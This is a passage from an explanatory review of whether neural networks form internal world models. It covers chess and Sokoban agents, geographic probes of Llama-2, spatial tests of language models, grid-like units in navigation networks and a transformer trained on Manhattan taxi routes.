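is the change in the concept that the layer's choice of moves would bring about on average. In the late layers, moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats gained weight, while attacking moves lost it.

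The researchers then steered the network in the opposite direction. They computed which change in the activations would most increase the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, averaged it over 10,000 positions from ordinary games, and subtracted it at layer 13, just before the last layer. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the direction or its strength.

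Steering can only help on these puzzles, since the network gets all of them wrong without it. In a fairer test on a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, steering raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.5%, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 newly failed. Steering in random directions helped far less.

Steering toward aggression might succeed simply because puzzles reward it, since the solutions to 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. Steering also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it does more than recover solutions the network had already found. But Sandmann and colleagues showed that the steering directions for threats and for the opponent's exposed king work better than expected from how closely those concepts track captures, checks and sacrifices. When they steered at layer 2 instead, about three quarters of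 the gain in the recovered puzzles still arose in the final layer. A preference for safe play is therefore a likely cause of many of the failures, although nobody has yet traced how the network implements it.

In the forgotten puzzles, the look-ahead information is accurate and raises the probability of the right move, but other influences outweigh it. A network can therefore choose the wrong move even when it contains the right information, and an intervention that changes the output does not show that the information will determine the network's move. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in every Leela network they examined but ran the causal tests on only one.

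### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Patching in Leela mostly makes the right move less likely. The evidence would be stronger if researchers gave a network a different plan and the network carried it out. Bush, Chung and colleagues did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent also sees the whole board, and its designers gave it no simulator for trying out moves.

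For each square, linear probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes performed far better on the agent's activations than on the raw board. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps, the predictions improved as it kept computing, which is consistent with the agent refining a plan.

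The researchers then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the direction for the desired first step to the start of the long one. An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. At the last layer, edits to the agent's own path succeeded in 98.8% of cases and edits to a box's path in 80.6%. Random directions of similar length succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively.

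In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan changed after the edits, including on squares they had not edited. This is evidence against the possibility that the "never" edit, which they repeated at every step, only kept the agent off certain squares without changing any plan. The agent also had to complete the rest of the level by itself. The researchers had specified the new behavior in advance, as with the edits to Othello boards, so this is more direct evidence that a network uses a plan than any of the patching results from Leela.

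## Llama-2: geographic coordinates from place names

Geography gives researchers an exact true state to check a probe against, as a board game does, because every town has a latitude and a longitude. Most of what a language model learns from text has no such state. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. They concluded that the models represent space and time linearly and that this gives them the "basic ingredients" of a world model, though not a model of how the world changes.

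### Reading coordinates from a name

Gurnee and Tegmark assembled six lists. Three contain place names: 39,585 from around the world (such as "Caspian Sea"), 29,997 from the United States and 19,838 from New York City. The other three contain 37,539 historical figures with their years of death, 31,321 songs, films and books with their release dates, and 28,389 newspaper headlines with their publication dates. The world list leaves out places whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 5,000 views in three years, since a model might never have learned about them.

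The researchers ran each name through the model and recorded the residual stream at the name's last token, by which point the model has processed the whole name. They then fitted a ridge regression to predict latitude and longitude, each as a separate weighted sum of these activations.

On names the probe had not seen, $R^2$ for world places was 0.88 in the smallest model (7 billion weights) and 0.91 in the largest (70 billion). Probes with a hidden layer did little better. The scores rose through the first half of the layers, then leveled off. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores.

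A linear probe cannot represent longitude as a loop. Places at 179° east and 179° west are close together, but the probe's weighted sum puts them at opposite edges of the map. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) looks for this loop in text-embedding-004, a model that turns a text into a single vector, though its method recovers only approximate coordinates.

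### Countries or coordinates?

Gurnee and Tegmark raise an important objection to their own result, which is that the model might represent only which country a place is in. Suppose the activations contain a separate direction for each country. A probe could learn the average latitude $\varphi_c$ of every country $c$ from its training labels and then output

$$\hat{y} = \sum_c \varphi_c\, m_c$$

where $m_c$ is 1 if the place is in country $c$ and 0 otherwise. Every Spanish town would land in the middle of Spain. The network would contain a list of memberships, and only the probe would contain a map.

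A probe can reach a high $R^2$ from country information alone. Suppose longitudes have a standard deviation of 70 degrees across the world and 14 degrees within each country. Predicting the mean longitude of each place's country would then give an $R^2$ of $1 - (14/70)^2 = 0.96$, higher than that of any of the Llama-2 probes.

To test for this, the researchers trained new probes that each left out one whole country, state, borough or period. They measured the error as the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to the target's true location than the target's own predicted position is. A perfect probe scores 0 and guessing scores 0.5. These are the results for the largest model:

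| List | $R^2$ | What they left out | Error with it included | Error with it left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.91 | a country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 0.86 | a state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York places | 0.36 | a borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.84 | a century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.89 | a decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | 0.75 | a year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

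When countries were left out of the probes' training data, the error for those countries more than doubled but stayed far below the level of guessing. The probes generally placed a missing country in the right direction from the center of the map, but at the wrong distance. If the model represented countries only as unrelated directions, a probe trained without Bolivia could not place Bolivian towns. Gurnee and Tegmark call this result weak evidence, because the model might also represent larger groups, and a direction for South America would be enough to place Bolivia roughly correctly.

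Accuracy fell much less for dates when periods were left out of training, perhaps because most of those periods have neighbors on both sides. The world probes also worked fairly well on types of place left out of their training, with an error of 0.147 compared with 0.113. This makes it less likely that the probe merely added together separate directions for the latitudes of cities and of natural landmarks.

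### What the spelling gives away

Some names reveal their location before any model processes them. A name ending in "-shire" is probably English, and "Iowa's Dallas County", which is how the lists write such names, contains its state. Garg measured how much a predictor can learn from spelling alone, using counts of every sequence of two to four characters in a name. The best score from these counts serves as the floor, and $U$ is the share of the headroom above it that the published Llama-2 probes recover:

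| List | Spelling floor | Probe $R^2$, smallest and largest model | $U$, smallest and largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88, 0.91 | 0.70, 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80, 0.86 | 0.63, 0.75 |
| New York places | 0.33 | 0.22, 0.36 | −0.17, 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79, 0.83 | 0.46, 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79, 0.89 | 0.75, 0.86 |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.56, 0.75 | 0.21, 0.54 |

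Spelling accounts for about two thirds of the raw score for world places. But the probes recover most of what remains, so Llama-2 must have learned a good deal about where places are that can't be inferred from the spelling of their names.

For New York, the smallest model's probe does worse than spelling, and the largest model's score lies within the floor's margin of error (0.29 to 0.37). New York place names often contain a borough or a number that gives a rough location. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that large enough models might form detailed maps of individual cities, since the largest model did best. Garg points out that larger models may instead make better use of clues in the names. The test that left out whole boroughs fits this explanation, because its error of 0.433 is not much better than guessing. Llama-2 may still have a map of New York, but these scores are not evidence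 of it.

The values of $U$ are approximate because Garg could not estimate the ceiling. Doing so would require knowing how well anyone could locate a place from its name. Garg set the ceiling to 1 instead, which can only lower a positive $U$.

### Maps from word statistics

An older objection is that the map may come from the statistics of text. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) proposed that nearby cities, such as Memphis and Nashville, tend to appear in similar contexts. They took 50 large US cities and three newspapers from the mid-1990s, counted how often each word occurred in each paragraph, and compressed the counts to 300 numbers per word, a method called latent semantic analysis. Two cities get similar numbers if they appear among similar words, even if no paragraph mentions both.

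They then arranged the cities on a plane so that cities with similar numbers were close together, and compared the arrangement with the real map. The correlation was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. These maps are crude, but they were built without any coordinates, whereas the Llama-2 probes were trained on thousands of labeled places.

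Labels also determine whether north or south is at the top of the map. Gatti et al. (2022) report in *Spatial representations without spatial computations* that the earlier text-based maps could not distinguish the true layout from one with north and south reversed. They argue that a geographical map can arise without any spatial computation or dedicated spatial memory.

Gurnee and Tegmark knew of this work but thought it was limited to a few hundred famous cities and fairly weak correlations. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) therefore applied the approach to Gurnee and Tegmark's own lists. Barenholtz used static word vectors, which give each word a fixed set of numbers based on the words it tends to occur with. The vector for a name is the average of its words' vectors, and no network processes the name. Linear probes on these vectors predicted the coordinates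 of world places with an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59, and years of death with an $R^2$ of 0.42 to 0.57.

These figures are well below Llama-2's, but averaging word vectors is a crude method that cannot distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Barenholtz also tried vectors with a separate entry for every Wikipedia article. Probes on these vectors matched Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model, at predicting coordinates and the smallest Llama-2 model at predicting years of death.

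Barenholtz then found that Llama-2's remaining advantage came mostly from assigning places to the right country. One measure subtracts each country's average from both the true and the predicted coordinates and correlates the differences, so a predictor that identifies only the country scores 0. Neither the language models nor the word vectors ordered places well within countries.

This could still be consistent with the $R^2$ of 0.80 to 0.86 for places in the United States, even though they are all in one country, because states may play the same role there as countries do on the world map. Repeating Barenholtz's measure within states would show whether Llama-2 represents location in more detail than the state.

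### Whether a map in text counts against a world model

If fixed word associations support much of the same decoding, then decoding is poor evidence that a network has organized its knowledge as a map. The words associated with a country, such as those for its language and institutions, are much the same throughout it, so they help identify the country but are little help in determining which of two towns in it lies further north. We would therefore expect a model that relies on such associations to order places poorly within countries.

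However, a text-trained model can learn geography only from text, so finding geography in text statistics does not show that the model failed to learn it. A probe that does no better than a spelling baseline gives no evidence of learning, because the spelling is part of the input. Llama-2 must have learned word associations in training, though, because they are not part of a name like "Caspian Sea". Llama-2 therefore still knows where places are, but Barenholtz's result casts doubt on the form of that knowledge.

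A model might also begin with word associations and build a map from them. To find out whether it has, researchers would have to test what the model can do with the information. If it represents positions, changing a town's latitude in the model's internal representation should change every answer that depends on that latitude.

### Neurons for space and time

Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the model uses these directions by searching for single neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. They found several whose weights, used as probes themselves, track the latitude, longitude or date associated with a name. Since these neurons were never trained on coordinate labels, the directions are unlikely to be an artifact of fitting the probe. A neuron that reads from such a direction is also some evidence that the model uses it.

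They then intervened on a few neurons in the smallest model. To test one neuron that tracks release dates, they gave the model the title and creator of a work followed by "was written in 19", so that the next token would indicate the decade. Fixing the neuron at different values changed the predicted decade for all three works they tried, a song, a film and a book. This is good evidence that the neuron influences the dates the model predicts, although it might do so just by making certain digits more likely.

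For two neurons that track location, the researchers only set the activity to zero and listed the ten passages in which the model's next-token predictions worsened most. Zeroing one neuron made the model much worse at completing climate classifications, such as the code for a tropical savanna, and zeroing the other made it worse at predicting "Europe" after phrases like "one of the oldest cities in". Both effects are plausible for neurons that track location, but the ten worst passages do not show how much the neurons matter in general.

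None of these interventions changes the model's representation of where a place is, which would be the equivalent of flipping an Othello disc. One could shift the activation for Madrid along the probe's latitude direction until the probe reads the latitude of Oslo, then ask the model whether Madrid or London is further north and how cold Madrid's winters are. If the model uses this latitude, its answers should match the edited value. Edits in random directions would be one control. An edit that changes Madrid's country but keeps its latitude would help show whether the model relies on coordinates or on countries.

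### Steering relations between objects

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) intervened on spatial directions, but for household objects instead of cities. They gave a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and trained linear probes to identify the relation. The probes were almost perfectly accurate, which is unsurprising because each sentence states the relation.

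If the model represents space, the direction for "above and right" should be close to the sum of the directions for "above" and "right". For diagonal relations like this one, the cosine similarity between the direction and the sum averaged only 0.40 in the full activations, but 0.99 when the researchers kept only the few dimensions that best capture the relations. The model may represent space in a small part of its activations, but vectors also line up more easily in a space with few dimensions, so the 0.99 should be compared with a random baseline.

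To test use, they added a relation's direction to the activation just before the model answered and asked where the object was. They tried each relation 100 times:

| Relation added | Answers that matched it |
|---|---|
| Above | 100% |
| Below | 100% |
| Left | 100% |
| Right | 79% |
| In front | 62% |
| Behind | 5% |

The overall rate was 74.3%. Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it spans several tokens, but this does not explain why "behind", a single word, did far worse.

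The successes may also have a simpler explanation. The correct answer was the name of the added relation, so a direction that only makes the model more likely to output "left" would pass. A more convincing test would steer the cup from above the table to below it, then ask where the table is relative to the cup. A model that uses a spatial layout should answer "above", even though the edit favors the word "below".

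### A language model in an invented city

Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, invented a city with 1,024 places on a grid of roads 100 km across. They made each place name a single new token so that neither its spelling nor existing text could reveal where the place is. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on sentences that give the distance and compass direction from one place to another.

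After training on 80% of the pairs, the model predicted distances for the remaining pairs with an average error of 0.11%. A nonlinear probe on its last layer located places left out of the probe's training with an average error of 1.2 km, compared with 39 km before the model was trained. When the model was trained on 40% of the pairs, the probe's average error was still only 2.1 km.

This is much clearer evidence of a map than the Llama-2 scores are. It shows that a language model can combine local statements into a consistent layout. But the training sentences contain only distances and directions, and representing coordinates may be the easiest way to predict those for new pairs. Coordinates help far less in predicting ordinary text.

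Xia and colleagues then trained the model on descriptions of the quickest routes. It gave exactly the right route for 84% of the pairs in a test set whose places had never appeared together in training. A probe could also follow its position along a route, with an average error of 3 km. To see how it handled detours, they took 10,000 routes that it had predicted correctly and changed one step, on the fastest road of each:

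| Change to the route | Next road correct | Average distance from the destination at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A different road | 11.9% | 27 km |
| A different distance | 58.8% | 20 km |
| The opposite direction | 43.6% | 56 km |

The model recovered from detours better where its training routes had often turned, which suggests that it had learned some parts of the road network well and others poorly. Xia and colleagues suggest that when it fails, the model may not be tracking its position correctly after a detour, or it may lack information about which roads are available there. Probing for its position after each detour would help to distinguish these explanations. Xia and colleagues also did not intervene on the activations, so their results do not show whether the model uses the decoded coordinates to choose a route. A model can represent the locations of places accurately even if it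 has learned only some of the roads between them.

### Mazes and rooms described in text

Behavioral tests alone can examine larger models whose activations outsiders cannot record. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave mazes to Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-5-mini, Claude-Haiku-4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat, both as a list of which cells connect and as a drawing with characters for walls and open paths. When told to reason step by step, Gemini solved 86% of the smallest mazes from the lists but 34% from the drawings. Claude and DeepSeek showed a similar gap, while GPT-5-mini did about equally poorly with both formats.

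The researchers conclude that these models lack a robust spatial model, because a robust one would work in either format. The models may instead have trouble reading the input, specifically converting rows of characters into a layout. The scoring also counted a path as correct only if it matched the reference solution exactly, although some mazes had several workable routes. Given the lists, Claude solved 78% of the smallest mazes when told to reason first and none without that instruction. A low score may therefore reflect the prompt more than what the model represents.

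In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested language models on descriptions of simulated homes in eight languages. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-Flash and nine open models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, Falcon and SmolLM families. Some questions asked for facts about single objects, and others required imagining the room from a different viewpoint. In English, DeepSeek scored about 89% on the simple facts but roughly 25% on the viewpoint questions. Wherever a model scored above 40% on the simple facts, its viewpoint score was less than half as high. Reasoning step by step raised DeepSeek's viewpoint score by 32 percentage points but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 16.

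Both studies mostly tested small or older models, so their scores do not establish the limits of current systems. Pan and colleagues also tested people, who read the same text in their own languages and scored 0% on the viewpoint questions in all eight languages. The researchers attribute this to how hard it is to hold a whole room in memory from text alone. People clearly can represent rooms, so a language model's failure on these questions is weak evidence that it cannot represent them.

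## Place cells and grid cells in artificial networks

Researchers looked for maps in rat brains decades before they looked for them in Llama-2. In the 1940s, the psychologist Edward Tolman argued that a rat in a maze builds a "cognitive map" of it instead of only linking each sight to a turn. As *New Approaches to 3D Vision* recounts, the discoveries of place cells in the early 1970s and grid cells in 2005 appeared to confirm this and won the Nobel Prize in 2014.

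### Spatial cells in the rodent brain

Place cells, which lie in the hippocampus, are active mainly when the animal is in one spot. Moser, Roudi and colleagues (2014) write in *Grid cells and cortical representation* that a place cell's pattern of activity in one environment has no discernible relation to its pattern in another. Head-direction cells work like a compass. According to *Adapting hippocampus multi-scale place field distributions in cluttered environments optimizes spatial navigation*, they respond to landmarks and also to the animal's own movements, so the animal can stay oriented in the dark. Border cells are active near walls.

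Grid cells lie in the medial entorhinal cortex, which sends signals to the hippocampus. Each cell is active at many spots, which form a triangular lattice across the floor the animal explores. Cells in the same group, called a module, have the same lattice spacing and orientation, and the spacing grows by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5 from one module to the next.

Neuroscientists take these cells as evidence of a map because their activity follows the animal's location and not just what it sees. Grid cells also suggest how a brain could calculate with locations. On a straight track, a module with spacing $\lambda$ reveals only the remainder

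$$\phi = x \bmod \lambda$$

where $x$ is the animal's position. With spacings of 30 and 40 cm, an animal at 70 cm has remainders of 10 and 30, and no other position on the first 120 cm has both. A goal at 100 cm has remainders of 10 and 20. Subtracting the animal's remainders from the goal's gives 0 and −10, and the shortest move that fits both is 30 cm forward. An animal that could do this in two dimensions could head straight for a remembered goal, even across ground it had never covered.

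### A network that tracks its own position

In 2018 there was still no direct evidence that animals use grid cells to reach goals in this way. Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, tested the idea in an artificial agent. They first trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one moment to the next, on path integration, the task of tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. The network received a simulated rat's speed and turning as it wandered around a square arena 2.2 m wide. At each step it had to output the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells. For a rat at position $x$, the target for place cell $i$ was

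$$c_i = \frac{e^{-\lVert x - \mu_i \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert x - \mu_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the cell's preferred spot and $\sigma$ sets how wide an area it responds to.

After 15 seconds of movement, the network's position estimate was off by 16 cm on average, compared with 91 cm before training. Of the 512 units in the layer before the output, 129 resembled grid cells. Their spacings clustered around 47, 70 and 106 cm, each about 1.5 times the one before. Some other units resembled head-direction and border cells. The grid-like units reappeared in 100 repeats of the training, but they did not appear without regularization such as dropout, which silences a random half of the layer's units at each step.

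The network unsurprisingly contains its position, because its training targets contain it too. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model excludes this trivial case. The grid format, which nobody had explicitly asked for, is the interesting result.

Banino and colleagues then built the network into an agent that learned by reinforcement to find hidden goals. Whenever the agent reached the goal, it stored the activity of the grid-like layer, and a second recurrent network used this code to choose later movements. When the researchers replaced the stored code with the code for a random location, the agent went straight to that location and circled it, although nothing was there. This shows that the agent uses the code as a location, since the edit changed its destination predictably. Silencing the most grid-like units in the code harmed performance more than silencing units that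 were not grid-like. The agent reached goals more often than an expert human player and took shortcuts as soon as doors opened.

### The design choices behind the grids

Banino and colleagues wrote that grid-like units emerge in "a generic network trained to path integrate". Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to see how generally this holds. They varied the design, the training method and the targets, concentrating on settings that had produced grids before. Most networks learned to track position with an error below 10 cm, but few had grid-like units, even under a lenient test that required only one unit with a high grid score. The grid score measures how well a map of a unit's activity matches itself after a 60-degree rotation.

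The targets made most of the difference:

| What the network had to output | Accurate position | Grid-like units |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal and vertical coordinates | Usually | No |
| Distance and angle | Usually | No |
| Simulated place cells with one simple bump each | Usually | No |
| A narrow bump minus a wider one | Usually | With some settings |
| The same, with varied widths and several bumps per cell | Yes | No |

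Real place cells vary in width, and many have several bumps, so the targets in the last row are the most realistic. Real place cells also lack the ring of inhibition that subtracting the wider bump creates.

Older, hand-built models of grid cells explain why that ring matters. In those models each neuron excites its near neighbors and inhibits others further away, with a strength at distance $\Delta x$ of

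$$f(\Delta x) = \alpha_E\, e^{-\Delta x^2/2\sigma_E^2} - \alpha_I\, e^{-\Delta x^2/2\sigma_I^2}$$

The pattern that grows depends on the wave that $f$ amplifies most, which one finds from its Fourier transform:

$$\tilde f(k) = \alpha_E \sigma_E\, e^{-\sigma_E^2 k^2/2} - \alpha_I \sigma_I\, e^{-\sigma_I^2 k^2/2}$$

Without the second term, $\tilde f$ is largest at $k = 0$, which means uniform activity and no pattern. Subtracting the wider bump reduces the long waves most and can move the peak to some $k^* > 0$, which produces a repeating pattern with spacing $2\pi/k^*$. Ben Sorscher and colleagues had shown that training a network on a set of targets has a similar effect, with the correlations between the targets taking the place of the connections. The programmer's choice of targets therefore also determines, perhaps unintentionally, whether a grid can form and how wide its spacing is. Schaeffer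 and colleagues found that the spacing grew with the width of the target bumps and that nearly every network had only one spacing, whereas a rat has several modules with different spacings.

Grids did not always form, even with favorable targets. Some earlier papers described making the targets by subtracting one bump from another of equal height, but their code normalized the bumps before subtracting. Networks trained on the targets as described formed no grids. In a dense search of other heights, one run out of 1,086 had higher grid scores than the normalized version, but two repeats that changed only the random seed scored poorly.

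Sorscher and colleagues also argued that the hexagonal patterns in Banino's network were no better than those in smoothed random noise. Banino and colleagues had compared their units with shuffled versions of the same activity maps. Smoothed noise is a stricter baseline because it can contain fairly evenly spaced blobs. This objection does not affect the false-goal test, which shows that the agent uses the stored code whether or not the code is really a grid.

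Path integration, which means tracking position by adding up movements, may still help explain why brains have grid cells. In *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review networks that must represent position efficiently. Efficiency alone produces hexagonal patterns whose axes point in different directions, while several networks that also path-integrate form a module with shared axes. Yet *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) reports grid-like units in a vision network that has no memory and so cannot path-integrate. In that network, the learning rate and a limit on the size of each training step determined whether the pattern was hexagonal or square. In *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*, Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues trained a path-integrating network that formed place-like units without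 relying on grid cells.

Recordings from rat pups raise another problem with treating these networks as models of how grid cells develop. A grid repeats in two directions, so moving far enough in either one returns a module to the same activity, and the module's possible states form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development* (2026) found this structure ten days after birth, before the pups open their eyes or explore. An individual rat, unlike these networks, therefore does not need to practice navigation to acquire the structure, although evolution may have selected it because it helps with navigation.

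Thousands of networks tracked position accurately without any grid-like units, so the absence of a familiar cell type is poor evidence that a network lacks a spatial representation.

### Predicting brain recordings without sharing the mechanism

Other researchers had used networks of this kind to predict recordings from the entorhinal cortex of mice. Their encoding model predicted each neuron's activity map as a weighted sum of the maps of a network's units. The best networks explained nearly as much of the variance as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues found this puzzling, because the same networks had few grid-like units, had only one grid spacing and were trained on unrealistic targets.

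They suspect that the scores partly reflect dimensionality, meaning how many independent patterns a network's activity contains. A common measure is the participation ratio,

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activity along its $i$-th principal direction. Four directions with equal variance give a PR of 4. If one direction has a variance of 9, another 1 and the rest 0, the PR is only about 1.2.

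A place cell on a circular track 100 cm long shows why more dimensions help. Let its activity be a smooth bump with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and let the units of an artificial network be plain sine and cosine waves of equal strength. None of them looks like a place cell, but a weighted sum of them can:

| Waves in the network | PR | Best $R^2$ for the place cell |
|---|---|---|
| One cycle per lap | 2 | 0.74 |
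| One and two cycles | 4 | 0.97 |
| One, two and three cycles | 6 | 0.998 |

The score approaches 1 even though the only change to the network is that it has more waves. This kind of regression needs enough varied, smooth patterns to combine, and a network can produce them without working the way the brain does.

Schaeffer and colleagues trained five types of network and compared their PR with the published scores for mice. Networks with a higher PR had higher scores. They warn that this correlation is not yet strong evidence, and they could not examine the original analysis because its code was not public. Two other groups then reported the same relationship for vision in macaques and hearing in humans. The regression can give a large weight to a minor pattern, so having many patterns can raise a network's score, whatever their role in its own computation. Representational similarity analysis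 has a different problem, because a few dominant features can determine the score.

### Spatial units in networks that never navigate

Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, looked for spatial cells in networks that had not been trained on a spatial task. They built a virtual laboratory and took pictures in 24 directions from each of 289 locations in a square area. They gave these pictures to image classifiers, some trained to recognize objects and others with random weights, and fitted linear decoders to the activations.

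The decoders recovered the location, the facing direction and the distance to the nearest wall for places left out of their training. Luo and colleagues measure the location error as a fraction of the area's width, and always guessing the center would miss by about 40% on average. All the networks did far better than this and than random guessing, even when the decoders learned from only 30% of the locations. Training the network made decoding more accurate for one classifier, VGG-16, but every design gave low errors even with random weights.

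Many units also met standard criteria for place, head-direction or border cells. Luo and colleagues removed the units that met them best and fitted new decoders to the rest. Decoding errors hardly changed, even after they removed a large share of these units, and removing the same number of random units had a similar effect. Errors rose more when they removed the units with the largest decoder weights, but decoding still worked after they removed many of these. They conclude that such cells are an inevitable by-product of complex networks and have no special role in spatial cognition.

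The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. Pictures from neighboring spots look alike, so almost any network that preserves some of this similarity will have units that respond to places. But the removal test shows only that other units contain the same information. The networks never navigate, so the experiment could not show which units navigation depends on. Reviewers of *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* made this objection and suggested removing the units from a network that has to navigate. They also pointed to experiments that directly manipulated spatial cells in animals, and asked why the study included no grid cells.

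Many of the units may also resemble spatial cells only superficially. One reviewer noted that the border units seem to respond to a wall seen from a particular angle, while many border cells in the brain respond whichever way the animal faces. Spatial cells in rodents also keep responding in the dark, when these networks would receive no useful input. Luo and colleagues reply that they offer their networks as a null hypothesis, not a model of the brain, and that researchers should rule it out before they give a cell type a special role.

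Randomness may even explain part of the pattern of place fields seen in animals. *Universal statistics of hippocampal place fields across species and dimensionalities* (2025) reproduces the arrangement and shapes of place fields in bats and rodents by cutting off a smooth random function at a threshold. Random inputs could still give a brain a usable code for location, because downstream neurons can learn which cells are active in which places.

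To show that a network has learned a spatial representation, researchers therefore need both baselines from the Othello studies, which apply the same probe to an untrained copy of the network and to the raw input (here, the pixels). The untrained network can be the stricter baseline, because random nonlinear units can make a property linearly decodable even when no weighted sum of the input reveals it. But an untrained network can also lose information that the input contains, which makes it too easy to beat. Luo and colleagues tested untrained networks, but their other baselines did not use the images. Fitting a decoder to the pixels would show whether the networks made location easier to decode.

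### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, studied blind agents navigating virtual copies of real houses that were new to them. At each step, an agent received only the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading relative to the start. Because the agent is given its position, decoding that position from the network would not be evidence of a world model. The input doesn't include the walls, however, so the agent has to discover them by bumping into them.

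The agents reached the goal in 95.1% of attempts. Their path efficiency was 62.9%, where a successful attempt scores the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the agent's path, and a failure scores 0. A simple rule that heads for the goal and follows any wall it meets had an efficiency of 46%, even when the researchers told it which way to turn. The agents almost never succeeded when Wijmans and colleagues limited their memory to the latest observation, and performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps.

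To find out what the memory contains, the researchers let one agent travel from a start to a goal, then copied its final memory into a second agent at the start. They had trained the second agent to navigate with an inherited memory, while leaving the first agent unchanged. The second agent skipped the first agent's detours and reached an efficiency of 85.0%. The inherited memory helped equally on the return journey from the goal to the start, which would be hard to explain if the memory were just a list of moves.

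The second agent, with the inherited memory, scored 22 points higher than the first. Only about 13 of those 22 points came from the memory, since a second agent that started with an empty memory scored about 13 points lower than one that inherited it. When the researchers moved an untrained network along the same path, its memory helped no more than an empty one, so the first agent had learned to store something useful about the house.

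This is stronger evidence than a decoding score because the inherited memory changed how the second agent behaved. However, that agent was trained separately to read the memory, so its success shows that the information can be used for navigation, but not that the first agent used it the same way. The experiments with shortened memories show that the first agent depended on what it had stored, but they don't show that it used a map.

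Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network to use the agent's final memory to draw the open floor within 2.5 m of where the agent had been. They scored each drawing by dividing the area where the predicted and true floor overlapped by the total area the two covered. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for the untrained memory. The drawings often included walls the agent had never touched, such as the far side of a corridor. The drawing network must account for part of this, because it could learn what houses usually look like.

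The untrained memory may be too easy a baseline, since a random network probably retains little of a long route. A stricter baseline would give the drawing network the full list of the agent's positions. If it drew equally good maps from that list, this would mean the agent had remembered its route rather than worked out the layout. The agent's memory does not keep the whole route, however. Decoders recovered past positions less accurately when they were part of a detour, so any map the memory contains favors places that matter for reaching the goal.

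For agents with a depth camera, the researchers found no conclusive evidence of a decodable map, although sighted agents can take much more efficient paths. They suspect that sight allows simpler strategies, so the agents have less need to build a map. The agents' memory might also contain the layout in a form that the decoder could not read.

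## The Manhattan taxi model: an accurate map and unreliable routes

The blind agents moved through continuous space, where a correct map is hard to define exactly. A street network is easier to check because it has a finite number of intersections and streets. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan and gave them the compression and distinction tests described earlier for Othello. They concluded that the transformers were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". In September 2026, another team examined the activations of one of these transformers and found an accurate map.

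### Three ways to generate a ride

Vafa and colleagues used public records of taxi pickups and dropoffs in early 2014, and a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. They wrote each ride as a list of the starting intersection, the destination, the direction of every move (one of eight, such as N or SW) and an end marker. The transformers learned to predict the next item. They never received coordinates or the names of the intersections along the way, so they could infer the taxi's position only from its starting point and moves. At a typical intersection, only two of the eight directions have a street.

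The records don't include the route a taxi took, so the researchers generated routes in three ways and trained a separate model on each:

| Training rides | How the researchers generated them | Number of rides | Weights in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Shortest route between a real pickup and drop-off | 2.9 million | 89 million |
| Noisy shortest paths | The same, after lengthening streets at random to imitate traffic | 31 million | 1.5 billion |
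| Random walks | Random start, random length, random legal move at each intersection | 91 million | 1.5 billion |

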